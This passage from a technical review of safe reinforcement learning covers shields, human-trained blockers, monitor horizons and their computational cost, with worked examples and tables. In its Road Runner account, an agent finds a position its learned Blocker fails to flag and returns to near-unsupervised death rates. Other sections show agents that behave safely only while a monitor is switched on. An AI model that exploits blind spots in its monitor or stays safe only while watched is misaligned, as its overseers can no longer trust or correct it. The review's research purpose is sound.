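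*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) offers a reason why training without a mask can go wrong. A neural network uses the same features for many states, so training that makes an action less likely where it is invalid also makes it less likely in unvisited states, where it may be valid. Similarly, a car that learns not to accelerate near obstacles could become less likely to accelerate on an open road.

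### Human Intervention RL

An early system that both blocked and penalised actions relied on a person to recognise the danger. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, called it Human Intervention RL and tested it on three Atari games:

1. A person watches the agent play a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent is about to do something catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe action, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward.
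2. A neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's decisions. The researchers set its threshold low enough to catch nearly every catastrophe, at the price of some false alarms.
3. The Blocker takes over both jobs for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game at full speed.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | no catastrophes |
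| *Space Invaders* | shooting the player's own defensive barriers | no catastrophes |
| *Road Runner* | losing a life on the first level | deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment, so the person didn't need to look far ahead. Xu and colleagues later tested a version of the method on simulated robots and pucks. It worked well on a puck that could stop at once, but not on one that had to start braking several steps earlier.

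Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalty but could take catastrophic actions once the human phase was over. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These agents had far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight but never stopped having them, and they earned less reward than the agents with a Blocker.

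In *Pong*, the cause was forgetting, the problem that intrinsic fear was meant to solve. Even an agent that had mastered the game with the Blocker's help attempted a catastrophic action about once every 80 episodes. When the researchers stopped it from learning, the rate fell to about one in 300, and to zero if it also always took its most probable action. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders describes the aim as an agent that no longer proposes blocked actions and is therefore safe to deploy. The *Pong* results suggest that an agent might reach that point and then start proposing such actions again if it keeps learning.

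*Road Runner* was harder because the agent could gain by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote, and the Blocker did not classify this position as dangerous. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

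An agent that learns to avoid danger also makes its monitor harder to train. In *Space Invaders*, once the person had stopped the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went near the other two. Collecting examples of those would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen. They estimate the labelling time as

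time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For *Pong*, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. If the agent had already known how to avoid most catastrophes and attempted one only every 100,000 observations, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, a later method that treats the start of a human intervention as a negative reward. The agent can then learn from the fact that the person stepped in, even if the correction was poor.

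### When one policy acts and another learns

With a shield, the actions that reach the environment also come from a different policy than the agent's own. This shielded policy is the agent's policy with the unsafe choices removed. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, explain that many algorithms update the agent's policy as if it had chosen those actions by itself, which can lead to a worse policy even when the shield makes no mistakes.

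Suppose a policy accelerates 50% of the time, holds its speed 40% and brakes 10%. The shield rejects accelerating and makes the policy choose again, so the car holds its speed 80% of the time and brakes 20%. Holding speed is the better choice, with a return of −1 compared with −1.2 for braking. The average return is −1.04.

In its basic form, a policy-gradient algorithm gives each action a score, which it converts into a probability. It changes the score in proportion to

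(probability that the car takes the action × its return) − (probability under the policy being updated × average return).

| Action | Agent's policy | Shielded policy | Change if the algorithm ignores the shield | Change if it updates the shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 50% | 0% | +0.52 | 0 |
| Hold speed | 40% | 80% | −0.38 | +0.03 |
| Brake | 10% | 20% | −0.14 | −0.03 |

The algorithm that ignores the shield makes the forbidden action more likely, although the car has never tried it. It also lowers the score for holding speed by more than the score for braking, so the shielded car brakes more often. If the algorithm kept making this update, the car would end up holding its speed about 55% of the time and braking 45%, when it should always hold its speed. Many algorithms subtract an estimate of the average return before each update. An exact estimate would remove the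 error completely in this example, but learned estimates are rarely exact.

Yang and colleagues state that an algorithm learning from another policy's actions is guaranteed to find the best policy only if that other policy sometimes takes every action the learned policy might take. A shield that forbids actions breaks this condition.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, states that an algorithm that converges without a shield also converges with one, provided the shield stays fixed. The two claims are compatible. If the algorithm records the proposed action, the shield is part of the environment and there is no mismatch. The agent then learns the best way to behave with that shield in place, which may be a bad way to behave without it. This argument does not cover a shield that is still learning, because such a shield changes during training.

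### Reweighting actions by their safety

Yang and colleagues remove the mismatch by making the shield part of the policy. Their probabilistic logic shield multiplies the probability of each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s),

where π is the agent's own policy, π⁺ is the shielded policy, and P(safe | s) is the average safety of the actions that π would choose.

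The safety probabilities come from sensor readings and a short list of rules. Suppose a sensor gives an 80% chance that there is an obstacle ahead. If there is one, accelerating causes a crash 90% of the time, holding speed causes one 25% of the time, and braking never does. The probability of being safe is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28 for accelerating and 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.8 for holding speed.

| Action | Agent's policy | Probability of being safe | Product | Shielded policy |
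|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 50% | 0.28 | 0.14 | 24% |
| Hold speed | 30% | 0.80 | 0.24 | 41% |
| Brake | 20% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 34% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.58 | 100% |

The chance of a safe action rises from 58% to about 74%. The car still accelerates about a quarter of the time, because the shield makes risky actions less likely without forbidding them. If the agent's policy accelerated 98% of the time, the shielded policy would still do so about 94% of the time.

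Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss, a penalty equal to

−ln(probability that the shielded policy acts safely),

multiplied by a weight α. In the example, the loss before weighting is 0.30. For the policy that nearly always accelerates, it is 1.14, so training pushes that policy harder towards safer actions. Because the rules give a safety probability for every available action, the agent can learn that accelerating is dangerous without trying it. With perfect safety information, Yang and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best policy.

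They tested it on two grid games, *Stars* and *Pacman*, and on *Car Racing*, in which a car must stay off the grass. The table shows how many fewer violations the full method had during training than each alternative. The "noisy" sensors were still over 99% accurate.

| Compared with | Perfect sensors | Noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 50.2% fewer | 51.3% fewer |
| A shield that rejects unsafe actions | 25.7% fewer | 24.5% fewer |
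| The safety loss alone | 24.7% fewer | 25.5% fewer |
| Reweighting alone | 10.8% fewer | 15.5% fewer |

(The paper swaps the equation numbers for the last two versions, so these figures follow its wording rather than the numbering.) The full method earned about the same reward as the unshielded and rejecting agents, or slightly more. Safety weights between 0.1 and 1 generally led to fewer violations and more reward than lower or higher weights.

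Reweighting alone led to fewer violations than the safety loss alone in the grid games, but to more in *Car Racing*. The car's sensors detect nearby grass but don't account for the car's momentum, so a shield that relies on them can allow an action that comes too late to keep the car off the grass. The rejecting shield did even worse in *Car Racing*, with 18% more violations than no shield.

### Taking the monitor away

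Because an agent can perform perfectly with a monitor and fail without it, Hamilton and colleagues tested every trained agent with the monitor on and off. In their docking tasks, a spacecraft must approach another while obeying a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. The table gives results for PPO agents in the two-dimensional task, with a monitor that uses a formula to decide when to intervene.

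| Training | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Violations per episode, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No monitor, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Monitor, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |

The agent trained with a monitor and no penalty still docked often when the monitor was removed, but it broke the speed limit about 155 times in an average episode of 230 steps. Agents trained with the penalty broke it about once per episode, whether or not they also had a monitor during training. In this task, the agents learned to obey the limit from the penalty, and the monitor kept them safe while they learned.

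Penalising agents did not always stop them from depending on the monitor. One monitor simulated a backup controller instead of using a formula. When it was switched off, successful dockings fell from 92% to 34% for agents trained without a penalty, and from 73% to 46% for agents trained with one. But in the three-dimensional version of the task, penalised agents did equally well with the monitor on or off. Results also varied between training runs with identical settings. Hamilton and colleagues did not test whether a larger penalty would have helped.

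Xu and colleagues tested their lookahead shield without its penalty. In their puck task, reaching the target gives a reward of 100 and entering the forbidden area, which lies in the way about a quarter of the time, gives −100. Without a shield, a puck that ignored the area would average 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50. Agents trained with blocking alone did better than this, but their results varied widely and they never reached the best policy. Xu and colleagues suggest that these agents learned about the danger only because the shield sometimes failed to stop them.

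If the monitor will be permanent, some dependence on it may be acceptable, and the agent needs to learn to work with it. *FAITH* (2026) reports that a policy trained without regard to its safety filter earned less reward once the filter was correcting its actions, and was slightly less safe. The number of interventions after training shows how much the policy still relies on the monitor. The extreme case is the Gaussian-process shield on *Hopper*, which intervened at every step.

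## How far ahead is far enough?

A monitor's horizon has to cover the time between the last chance to avoid an accident and the accident itself. For the car that never exceeds 10 m/s, this is about 20 steps. Designers seldom know the figure in advance, because most agents have no equivalent of the car's stopping-distance formula. Records of past accidents don't supply it either. They show when a robot fell, but not when the fall became unavoidable, which depends on what the robot could have done instead. In an emulator, a designer can look for that moment by rewinding from the accident and trying other actions, but this is impossible with a real fall. Ju and colleagues note that a slight scuff of the foot may topple a walking robot only several steps later. They chose their horizon of 25 steps by trying four different lengths.

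*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests basing the horizon on the length of the mission, the life of the battery, or the time a safety procedure needs. A horizon as long as the mission cannot be too short, but it may be impractical. A drone that flies for 20 minutes and makes ten decisions a second would need 12,000 steps. If the drone can land safely in 30 seconds, a horizon based on landing needs only 300 steps, but this works only if the drone can still land safely whenever the monitor triggers a landing.

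### Ten horizons in five environments

In August 2026, Brorholt and colleagues published the most systematic test of this question discussed so far in this report. They tested their probabilistic shield with ten horizons, from 6 to 200 steps, and kept the risk threshold at 5%. They used five small simulated environments with between 202 and 2,000 states, and did 100 training runs for each setting. After training, a model checker calculated the probability that the final policy would violate safety during an episode.

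The shield has a map of which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. It estimates these by counting what follows each action, and the researchers rebuild it from the new estimates every 1,000 episodes. Its default method gives each probability a lower and an upper bound. As long as the data agree with the current bounds, each one changes according to

new bound = (10 × starting bound + times the outcome occurred) / (10 + times the agent tried the action).

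If the data contradict the bounds, the 10 becomes a 5, so the new data count for more. Suppose a robot slips 5% of the time it attempts some action, and the bounds start at almost 0 and 1.

| Attempts | Slips | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 3.3% | 36.7% |
| 200 | 10 | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5.0% | 5.5% |

The default shield assumes the worst probabilities that the bounds allow, so at first it treats almost every action as dangerous. It cannot distinguish an action that has often gone wrong from one the agent has hardly tried. If the agent always followed the shield, it might never collect the data needed to correct the mistake.

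Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent explore outside the shield. At 5% of steps, it picks a random action from all those available, including forbidden ones. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped exploring once the shield allowed one route. That route was good enough in some environments, but in "antlion" and "gravity" the agent missed better ones. However, the shield does not protect the agent during unrestricted random steps, which occur five times on average in a 100-step episode.

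The table gives the probability of an unsafe episode, followed by the average reward, for six of the ten horizons.

| Horizon | Crossroads | Gravity | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1%, 9.57 | 47.1%, 24.61 | 8.2%, 14.50 | 3.1%, 6.42 | 3.3%, 48.50 |
| 25 | 40.1%, 9.57 | 21.5%, 22.16 | 8.3%, 14.89 | 4.2%, 5.71 | 3.7%, 56.31 |
| 50 | 40.1%, 9.57 | 13.2%, 19.36 | 8.3%, 14.89 | 4.9%, 4.67 | 3.4%, 57.12 |
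| 75 | 40.1%, 9.57 | 6.9%, 13.55 | 8.3%, 14.89 | 4.4%, 4.39 | 3.7%, 56.35 |
| 100 | 0.0%, 5.12 | 4.0%, 8.27 | 8.3%, 14.89 | 4.4%, 5.27 | 3.7%, 57.05 |
| 200 | 0.0%, 5.12 | 1.5%, 1.24 | 8.3%, 14.89 | 3.1%, 5.33 | 3.6%, 57.18 |

### A sudden change and a gradual one

In crossroads, the agent chooses between two roads at the start and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other earns more but may end in an accident. The shield allowed the risky road with horizons of up to 75 steps and blocked it with horizons of 100 steps or more. A 75-step shield calculates a high risk only when the agent is well along the road and can no longer leave it.

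The paper describes a risk of slipping at every step of this road. If that risk were constant, it would have to be about 0.5% per step to add up to 40.1%, and a 12-step shield would have calculated a risk of nearly 6% and blocked the road. Most of the danger is therefore probably towards the far end. A designer who tried horizons of 6, 12, 25, 50 and 75 steps would have found no difference between them and might have concluded that the horizon did not matter.

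In the gravity environment, the agent earns rewards by visiting a series of checkpoints near a gravity well, which may drag it in. The risk rises with proximity to the well, later checkpoints are more dangerous, and the agent can leave early through one of two exits. Each increase in the horizon made the agent safer and reduced its reward, but the safety gained per unit of reward lost kept shrinking. Going from 6 steps to 50 lowered the probability of an unsafe episode by 34 percentage points and the reward by about a fifth. Going from 100 to 200 lowered the probability by only 2.5 points and cut the reward by 85%.

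Much of the lost reward seems to come from poor estimates. Brorholt and colleagues also built a shield from the true probabilities. In gravity, agents using it earned 19.86 with a 4.5% chance of an unsafe episode. The learned shield with a 100-step horizon had almost the same risk, 4.0%, but agents using it earned only 8.27. Risk and reward also depended on how often the researchers rebuilt the learned shield. With the horizon at 100, rebuilding it every 250 episodes gave a risk of 0% and a reward of −2.32, while rebuilding it every 2,000 episodes gave a risk of 8.2% and a reward of 12.92.

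### Where a longer horizon brought no clear gain

Aircraft simulates two planes on crossing paths, one of which changes altitude at random. Its episodes end after 20 steps, so horizons of 25 and 200 cover the same future. Even a horizon of six steps gave almost the same safety as 20. But the risk stayed above 8%, higher than the 5% threshold. The shield needed more data here than elsewhere because one plane moves unpredictably. For most of training, the shield found no action under the threshold and allowed only those closest to the safest.

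Brorholt and colleagues explain how this can keep an agent on a mediocre route. If the agent finds an imperfect route early and uses it often, the bounds narrow for the states along it. Those states then look safer than unexplored ones, so the shield keeps the agent there even if a safer route exists. Looking further ahead cannot correct this, because the agent lacks information about the states it has not visited.

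In antlion, an ant has to get round a predator, and the closer the ant gets, the more likely it is to slip towards the predator. The risk was 3.1% with both the shortest and longest horizons, and 4.9% with a 50-step horizon. The ant also earned the most reward with the shortest horizon. The paper doesn't explain these results, and its table gives only averages, so some of the variation may be chance. In sinkholes, where the agent has to reach distant goals without falling into holes, the risk barely changed with the horizon, though the agent earned less reward with a six-step horizon than with the others.

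### More caution without more safety

Part of the effect in gravity may reflect a stricter shield more than better foresight. A threshold of 5% over six steps allows a constant risk of about 0.85% per step, while the same threshold over 200 steps allows only about 0.026%. By lengthening the horizon and keeping the threshold fixed, Brorholt and colleagues also made the shield over 30 times stricter about constant risks. A short horizon with a lower threshold might have prevented some of the same accidents, but they did not test this.

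Uncertainty about risk adds up over steps, just as real risk does. If an agent has to cross an area where the true risk is 0.01% per step, but the shield has only established that it is no more than 0.1%, the shield's upper bound on the total risk grows about ten times as fast as the true risk.

| Horizon | True risk | Risk the shield assumes | Allowed at a 5% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.06% | 0.6% | Yes |
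| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | Yes |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | No |
| 200 | 2.0% | 18.1% | No |

With a horizon of 100 steps, the shield forbids the crossing even though its true risk is well under the threshold. By the formula above, the agent would need to attempt an action about 10,000 times without an accident to lower the upper bound on that action's risk from 100% to 0.1%. If the shield keeps the agent away, those attempts can come only from random exploration. The shield may even allow a detour that is more dangerous than the crossing, if the agent has used the detour more and the shield has tighter bounds for it.

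Moving obstacles cause a similar problem for a monitor that plans for the worst case. If an obstacle can move one square per step on a grid, it could be in any of 5 squares after one step, 13 after two and 25 after three. On a 6 × 6 grid, 25 squares is more than two-thirds of the total. There may be no plan that fixes all the agent's moves in advance and avoids all those squares, although an agent that watched the obstacle and reacted could get past easily.

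A learned safety critic can cause more accidents if its horizon is too long. Ju and colleagues' robot earned less reward with a horizon of 50 steps than with 25, and under some conditions it also completed fewer episodes without a failure. The researchers suggest that a critic with a long horizon fits its training conditions too closely, so it corrects the robot more often but less appropriately. An unnecessary correction can unbalance a walking robot.

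### Tasks where a few steps helped

Yang and colleagues varied the horizon of their probabilistic logic shield in *Pacman*, where the agent collects stars and must avoid moving ghosts. A longer horizon requires sensors that cover more of the surrounding squares. The table gives return and violations on scales from 0 to 1.

| Horizon | Squares with sensors | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
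| 1 step | 4 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 steps | 12 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 steps | 24 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

Adding a second step of lookahead reduced violations by about 21%, and adding a third reduced them by a further 12%. The return rose slightly, so the extra caution did not hurt task performance. Yang and colleagues built a four-step version, but it ran so slowly that they report no safety results for it.

In the two-step version, the shield assumes that the agent moves once and then stands still, while each ghost may move to any neighbouring square. It therefore makes some moves less likely because of ghosts the agent could walk away from. This seems to have done little harm over two or three steps, but the assumption becomes less realistic over longer horizons, since few agents would stand still for 20 steps while a ghost approached.

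In grid worlds, looking even one step further ahead can matter. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield on agents whose surroundings had changed since training. The agents used Dyna-Q, an algorithm that learns from real moves and from moves simulated in a model of the environment. The shield checks whether the agent's preferred route is safe for the next N steps. If not, the shield simulates other moves in nearby squares, updates a temporary copy of the agent's value estimates and uses this copy to choose a new action.

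In one test, a new wall of four squares blocked the route the agent had learned. In the other, a gate that had been open during training stayed closed until the third time step. The table shows the number of steps the agent took, as a multiple of the fewest possible, averaged over six starting squares.

| Method | New wall | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop whenever the next move is unsafe | never arrived | 1.000 |
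| Predictive shield, N = 0 | never arrived | 1.073 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 |
| Agent retrained in the new world | 1.000 | 1.354 |

With N = 0, the agent went back and forth in front of the wall, while with N = 1 it found a way round. At the gate, the shield that simply stopped did best, but only because the gate opened soon. If the gate had stayed shut until the seventh step or later, going round would have been quicker.

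Whatever the value of N, none of the shielded agents could hit anything, because the shield checks every move against a controller that can keep the agent safe. Jin and colleagues assume that the designer already has this controller. Their results therefore show that a short horizon can be enough to find a good route in a small world, but not that it can be enough to prevent accidents.

### Looking ahead to the end of a manoeuvre

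A monitor's horizon can also vary with what the agent is doing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends the probabilistic logic shield from single actions to whole manoeuvres, known as options. In its example, a car accelerates towards a green traffic light. Accelerating is safe at that moment, but the car may be too close to stop when the light turns red.

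In their experiments, an agent in a simulated city chooses a direction and keeps going until the next junction. The probability that the manoeuvre is safe is the average, over the ways it might unfold, of the product of the safety probabilities of its steps. For example, ten steps that are each 99% safe make a manoeuvre that is about 90% safe. A safety critic learns this from experience using the target

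safety of this step × [1 if the manoeuvre ends here, otherwise the estimated safety of the rest].

The one-step shield already supplies the first factor, so the method needs no dynamics model. Unlike the safety critics in SQRL and Recovery RL, the critic does not discount later steps, so a danger at the end of a manoeuvre counts as much as one at the beginning.

The new shield led to 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield on a map where the agent has a 30% chance of repeating its last move at each step, and so may fail to turn away from pedestrians in time. With a critic trained in advance, the reduction was 98%, but this requires collecting data beforehand. On a larger map, agents with the one-step shield never learned to reach the goal. Agents that chose between manoeuvres without a shield did reach it, and adding the new shield, with a critic that learned during training, cut their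 violations by 87%. This second comparison is better evidence for the shield itself, because the agents had the same manoeuvres with and without it.

Ascari and colleagues chose the manoeuvres by hand and tested them in only one simulator. The formula also scores everything after the junction as 1, so the shield would approve a road that led safely to a junction where every exit was dangerous, just as the 75-step shield approved the risky road in crossroads.

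### When a shield needs no horizon

If a designer has a finite model of everything the environment might do, a shield can cover all future time. As *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains, the calculation starts with the set of unsafe states and works backwards. In each round, it adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set. It stops when a round adds nothing new, which must happen eventually because the number of states is finite.

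For the car, each round marks more of the road in front of the obstacle as dangerous at 10 m/s.

| Rounds | Distance at which a crash is unavoidable |
|---|---|
| 1 | less than 1.0 m |
| 5 | less than 4.4 m |
| 10 | less than 7.5 m |
| 20 | less than 10.0 m |
| 21 or more | less than 10.0 m |

The designer does not have to guess H*, because the calculation continues until it reaches H*. The shield then only has to check whether an action might lead into the dangerous set. From every state outside the set, at least one action is certain to keep the agent outside it, so these one-step checks protect the agent forever.

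Heck and colleagues point out that when outcomes depend on chance, a shield with this guarantee blocks any action that could later lead to harm, even if the probability is tiny. But it never interferes with a policy that is already completely safe. They also prove that a shield cannot both enforce a limit and leave every acceptable policy alone, though that result applies only when the designer tolerates some risk.

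With an unlimited horizon, a risk threshold cannot separate safer actions from more dangerous ones if every step carries some unavoidable risk. An agent that faces an unavoidable 0.01% risk of an accident at every step has a 63% chance of one within 10,000 steps, and over an endless future the chance is 100% whichever action it takes now. A shield with a 5% threshold would therefore reject every action, while the relative rule that Jansen and colleagues proposed would allow them all, because their long-run risks are equal.

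A designer who cannot calculate the whole set of safe states may still know some of them, such as those in which a car has stopped away from traffic. Model predictive shielding requires its backup policy to reach one of these known states within N steps. Here, a horizon that is too short makes the shield too strict instead of too lenient. If N is 10, the braking car can lose only 5 m/s in 10 steps, so the shield limits it to 5 m/s, even on an empty road. If N is 20, the limit is 10 m/s.

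## What does a longer horizon cost to compute?

However far ahead a monitor looks, it has to finish its calculation while the agent can still act on the result. Depending on the method, looking one step further can multiply the computation by 18, add a fixed amount, or add none when the agent chooses an action.

### Three rates of growth

An exhaustive search tries every sequence of actions. If the agent has n actions at each step, there are n^H sequences of H steps. With the 18 actions of an Atari game, that is about 1.9 million sequences for five steps and 3.6 trillion for ten. If an emulator plays 10,000 frames per second, and the monitor saves the game at every branch to avoid replaying shared beginnings, a full five-step search would take about 200 seconds and a ten-step search about 12 years.

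A backward calculation, like the one for the robot and the ledge, avoids this growth because it needs only one value per state for each number of remaining steps. With S states, n actions and k possible next states for each action, it needs about

S × n × k × H

multiplications, so doubling the horizon only doubles the work. The difficulty is S, because the table must list every state that matters for safety. An Atari console has 128 bytes of memory, which can hold 2¹⁰²⁴ different contents, a number with 309 digits. A game reaches only a tiny fraction of these, but Goodall and Belardinelli still judge the exact calculation much too big for Atari games.

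The third method is to simulate m random futures and count how many contain a violation. This takes m × H simulated steps for each action the monitor checks, however many states there are.

The table compares the methods for an agent with 18 actions. It assumes 2,000 states and four possible next states for the backward calculation, and 738 futures per action for sampling.

| Horizon | Exhaustive search: sequences | Backward calculation: multiplications | Sampling: simulated steps |
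|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 million | 720,000 | 66,420 |
| 10 | 3.6 trillion | 1.4 million | 132,840 |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 million | 265,680 |

Sampling seems to require the least computation, but it only estimates what one particular policy will do, while the other two methods can determine whether any safe continuation exists.

### How many futures are enough?

Let p be the true probability of a violation and p̂ the share of sampled futures that contain one. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent samples, limits the chance of a large error:

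P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the chance of error that the designer accepts, and solving for m gives

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an estimate within 0.05 of the truth at 95% confidence (ε = δ = 0.05), the monitor needs 738 futures. With 512 futures, the number that approximate model-based shielding uses, the error is at most about 0.06 at the same confidence. Halving the error takes four times as many futures. A longer horizon increases the computation for each future but not the number of futures required, because the horizon does not appear in the formula.

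The formula assumes a perfect simulator. The version given earlier for learned models requires four times as many futures, the number needed when sampling may account for only half of the permitted error.

An error of 0.05 is acceptable when the monitor is meant to detect risks of 20% or 30%, but it is far too large for rare catastrophes. Suppose one action leads to a catastrophe once in 10,000 times and another once in 1,000. If the monitor samples 738 futures for each, the samples will contain no catastrophe 93% of the time for the first action and 48% of the time for the second. The monitor will often estimate zero risk for both, although the second is ten times as dangerous.

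By Hoeffding's formula, estimating a risk of one in 10,000 to within 0.0001 takes about 184 million simulated futures. This is more than necessary here because the formula has to hold for every possible probability. A normal approximation, which accounts for the lower variance of rare events, gives about 154,000 futures for an estimate within half the true value. At 20 steps per future, checking one action still takes about 3 million simulated steps.

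Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, simulate a backup controller many times, fit a box around the states it reaches at each step, and let the agent act only if the boxes lie in the safe region. The backup controller plans T steps ahead every time it acts, so N sampled futures of T steps involve N × T planning problems, each T steps long. Doubling the horizon therefore doubles both the number of problems and the length of each. The paper adds shortcuts to make the method practical.

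### Measured times

The probabilistic logic shield by Yang and colleagues shows the steepest measured growth in this group. It turns its safety rules into a circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications. The shield compiles the circuit only once but evaluates it for each new state. The table shows the results for *Pacman*.

| Horizon | Circuit size | Time to compile | Time to evaluate |
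|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 116 | 0.29 s | 0.01 s |
| 2 steps | 1,073 | 0.70 s | 0.08 s |
| 3 steps | 8,246 | 1.70 s | 0.66 s |
| 4 steps | 373,676 | 15.94 s | 27.39 s |

The agents trained for 600,000 steps. If each step needed one evaluation, the shield would take less than two hours in total with a one-step horizon, about four and a half days with three steps, and 190 days with four.

The table compares backward calculation and sampling in small worlds, using RECREG, the shield with a learned backup policy. It gives the speeds that Goodall and Belardinelli report, converted into milliseconds per training step.

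| Environment | No calculation at each step | Backward calculation | 10,000 sampled futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.4 ms | 0.8 ms | 11 ms |
| Bridge crossing | 0.5 ms | 1.0 ms | 13 ms |
| 15 × 15 grid world | 0.5 ms | 1.9 ms | 17 ms |
| Small *Pacman* | 0.4 ms | 4.0 ms | 37 ms |

Sampling is about ten times slower here than the exact calculation, so it makes sense only when a world is too large to represent in a table.

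RAMPS, the shield with a linear model, is faster than either, averaging 0.23 ms per step for the pendulum and 0.40 ms for the four-legged ant. It treats the whole sequence of actions as one optimisation problem instead of testing sequences separately. The humanoid has 17 motor commands, so each step in the plan adds 17 numbers to choose, for a total of 85 over five steps. The shield solves a few such problems to find the longest workable horizon. Ambadkar and colleagues stop at five steps because the model's errors build up, so accuracy limits the horizon before computing time does.

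More careful reasoning about uncertainty can also take much more computation. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) compares shields for agents that cannot observe their true state directly, such as an aircraft that taxis by camera. In the taxiing task, on an AMD EPYC 9454P processor, a shield that keeps a single estimate of the state took 9.4 microseconds per decision. A shield based on sampling took 21.2 milliseconds, and one that uses linear programming to bound the possible estimates took 83.1 milliseconds, almost 9,000 times as long as the single-estimate shield. In a refuelling task, the sampling shield took 383.9 milliseconds, and the bounds were infeasible to compute. The paper describes the single estimate as the best lightweight option.

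Tracking risk over a whole episode can be fast, at least in small environments. Longer episodes added the most computation time to the online version of Heck and colleagues' shield, but an average query still took less than 4 ms with 200-step episodes.

### When the answer comes too late

A slow monitor makes training longer and can also delay decisions when the agent is in use. At the speeds above, RECREG would take about 6 minutes to run a million steps of the small *Pacman* game with no calculation at each step, 67 minutes with the backward calculation and 10 hours with sampling. During training, the simulator pauses while the monitor calculates, so the extra time is inconvenient but not dangerous. Outside a simulator, events continue during the calculation.

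Suppose the car is 10.5 metres from the obstacle, the point at which it must brake immediately, but it continues at 10 m/s until the monitor responds. The table uses delays similar to those above, which were measured on other tasks.

| Delay | Distance covered meanwhile | What happens when the car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 ms | less than 1 cm | stops with 0.5 m to spare |
| 21 ms | 0.21 m | stops with 0.29 m to spare |
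| 83 ms | 0.83 m | hits the obstacle at 1.8 m/s |
| 384 ms | 3.84 m | hits the obstacle at 5.8 m/s |

In all four cases, the monitor correctly calculates that the car can still stop if it brakes at 10.5 metres. In the last two, the car has entered an irrecoverable state by the time the calculation finishes.

The monitor can allow for the delay by first predicting where the car will be when the calculation ends, and then checking the 20 steps after that. This lengthens the horizon, which lengthens the calculation. If each step of horizon takes c seconds to compute, the car takes 10cH steps during the calculation, and the horizon has to satisfy

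H = 20 + 10cH.

If each step takes c = 0.05 seconds to compute, the horizon H is 40 steps and the calculation takes 2 seconds. If c is 0.1 seconds or more, no horizon is long enough, because each extra step takes at least as long to compute as the time it covers.

A late safety check does less harm if the agent has a safe default. In Bastani (2019), *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, every successful check confirms a backup manoeuvre for the next state. If the next check is late, the car can begin that manoeuvre and lose time instead of crashing, as long as the simulation was accurate. The check also takes little computation, at most about 21 simulated steps for the car.

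A slow check may be acceptable when decisions are far apart. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests shields in simulated diabetes treatment. Its predictive shield increased the running time of an evaluation on an ordinary processor from 2–11 seconds to 84–434 seconds, while a shield based on simple rules was much faster. The paper argues that the predictive shield's slowdown matters less in medical treatment than in fast control tasks.

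### Trying the likeliest path first

The simplest way to reduce the computation in an exhaustive search is to first check the actions the agent would choose anyway, as the Atari shield does. In the best case, a five-step check takes five simulated frames instead of 2 million. The shield also stores unsafe paths. If it has found that moving left and then firing three times loses a life, and the agent moves left, the shield can treat firing three times from there as unsafe without simulating it again.

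These savings don't change the shield's output in a deterministic game, but if chance affects the outcome, a remembered result may no longer apply. They reduce the typical running time much more than the worst-case time. When every sequence is unsafe, the shield has to try them all, so it may be slowest when the agent is in most danger. Giacobbe and colleagues found that its computation still grew exponentially with the horizon.

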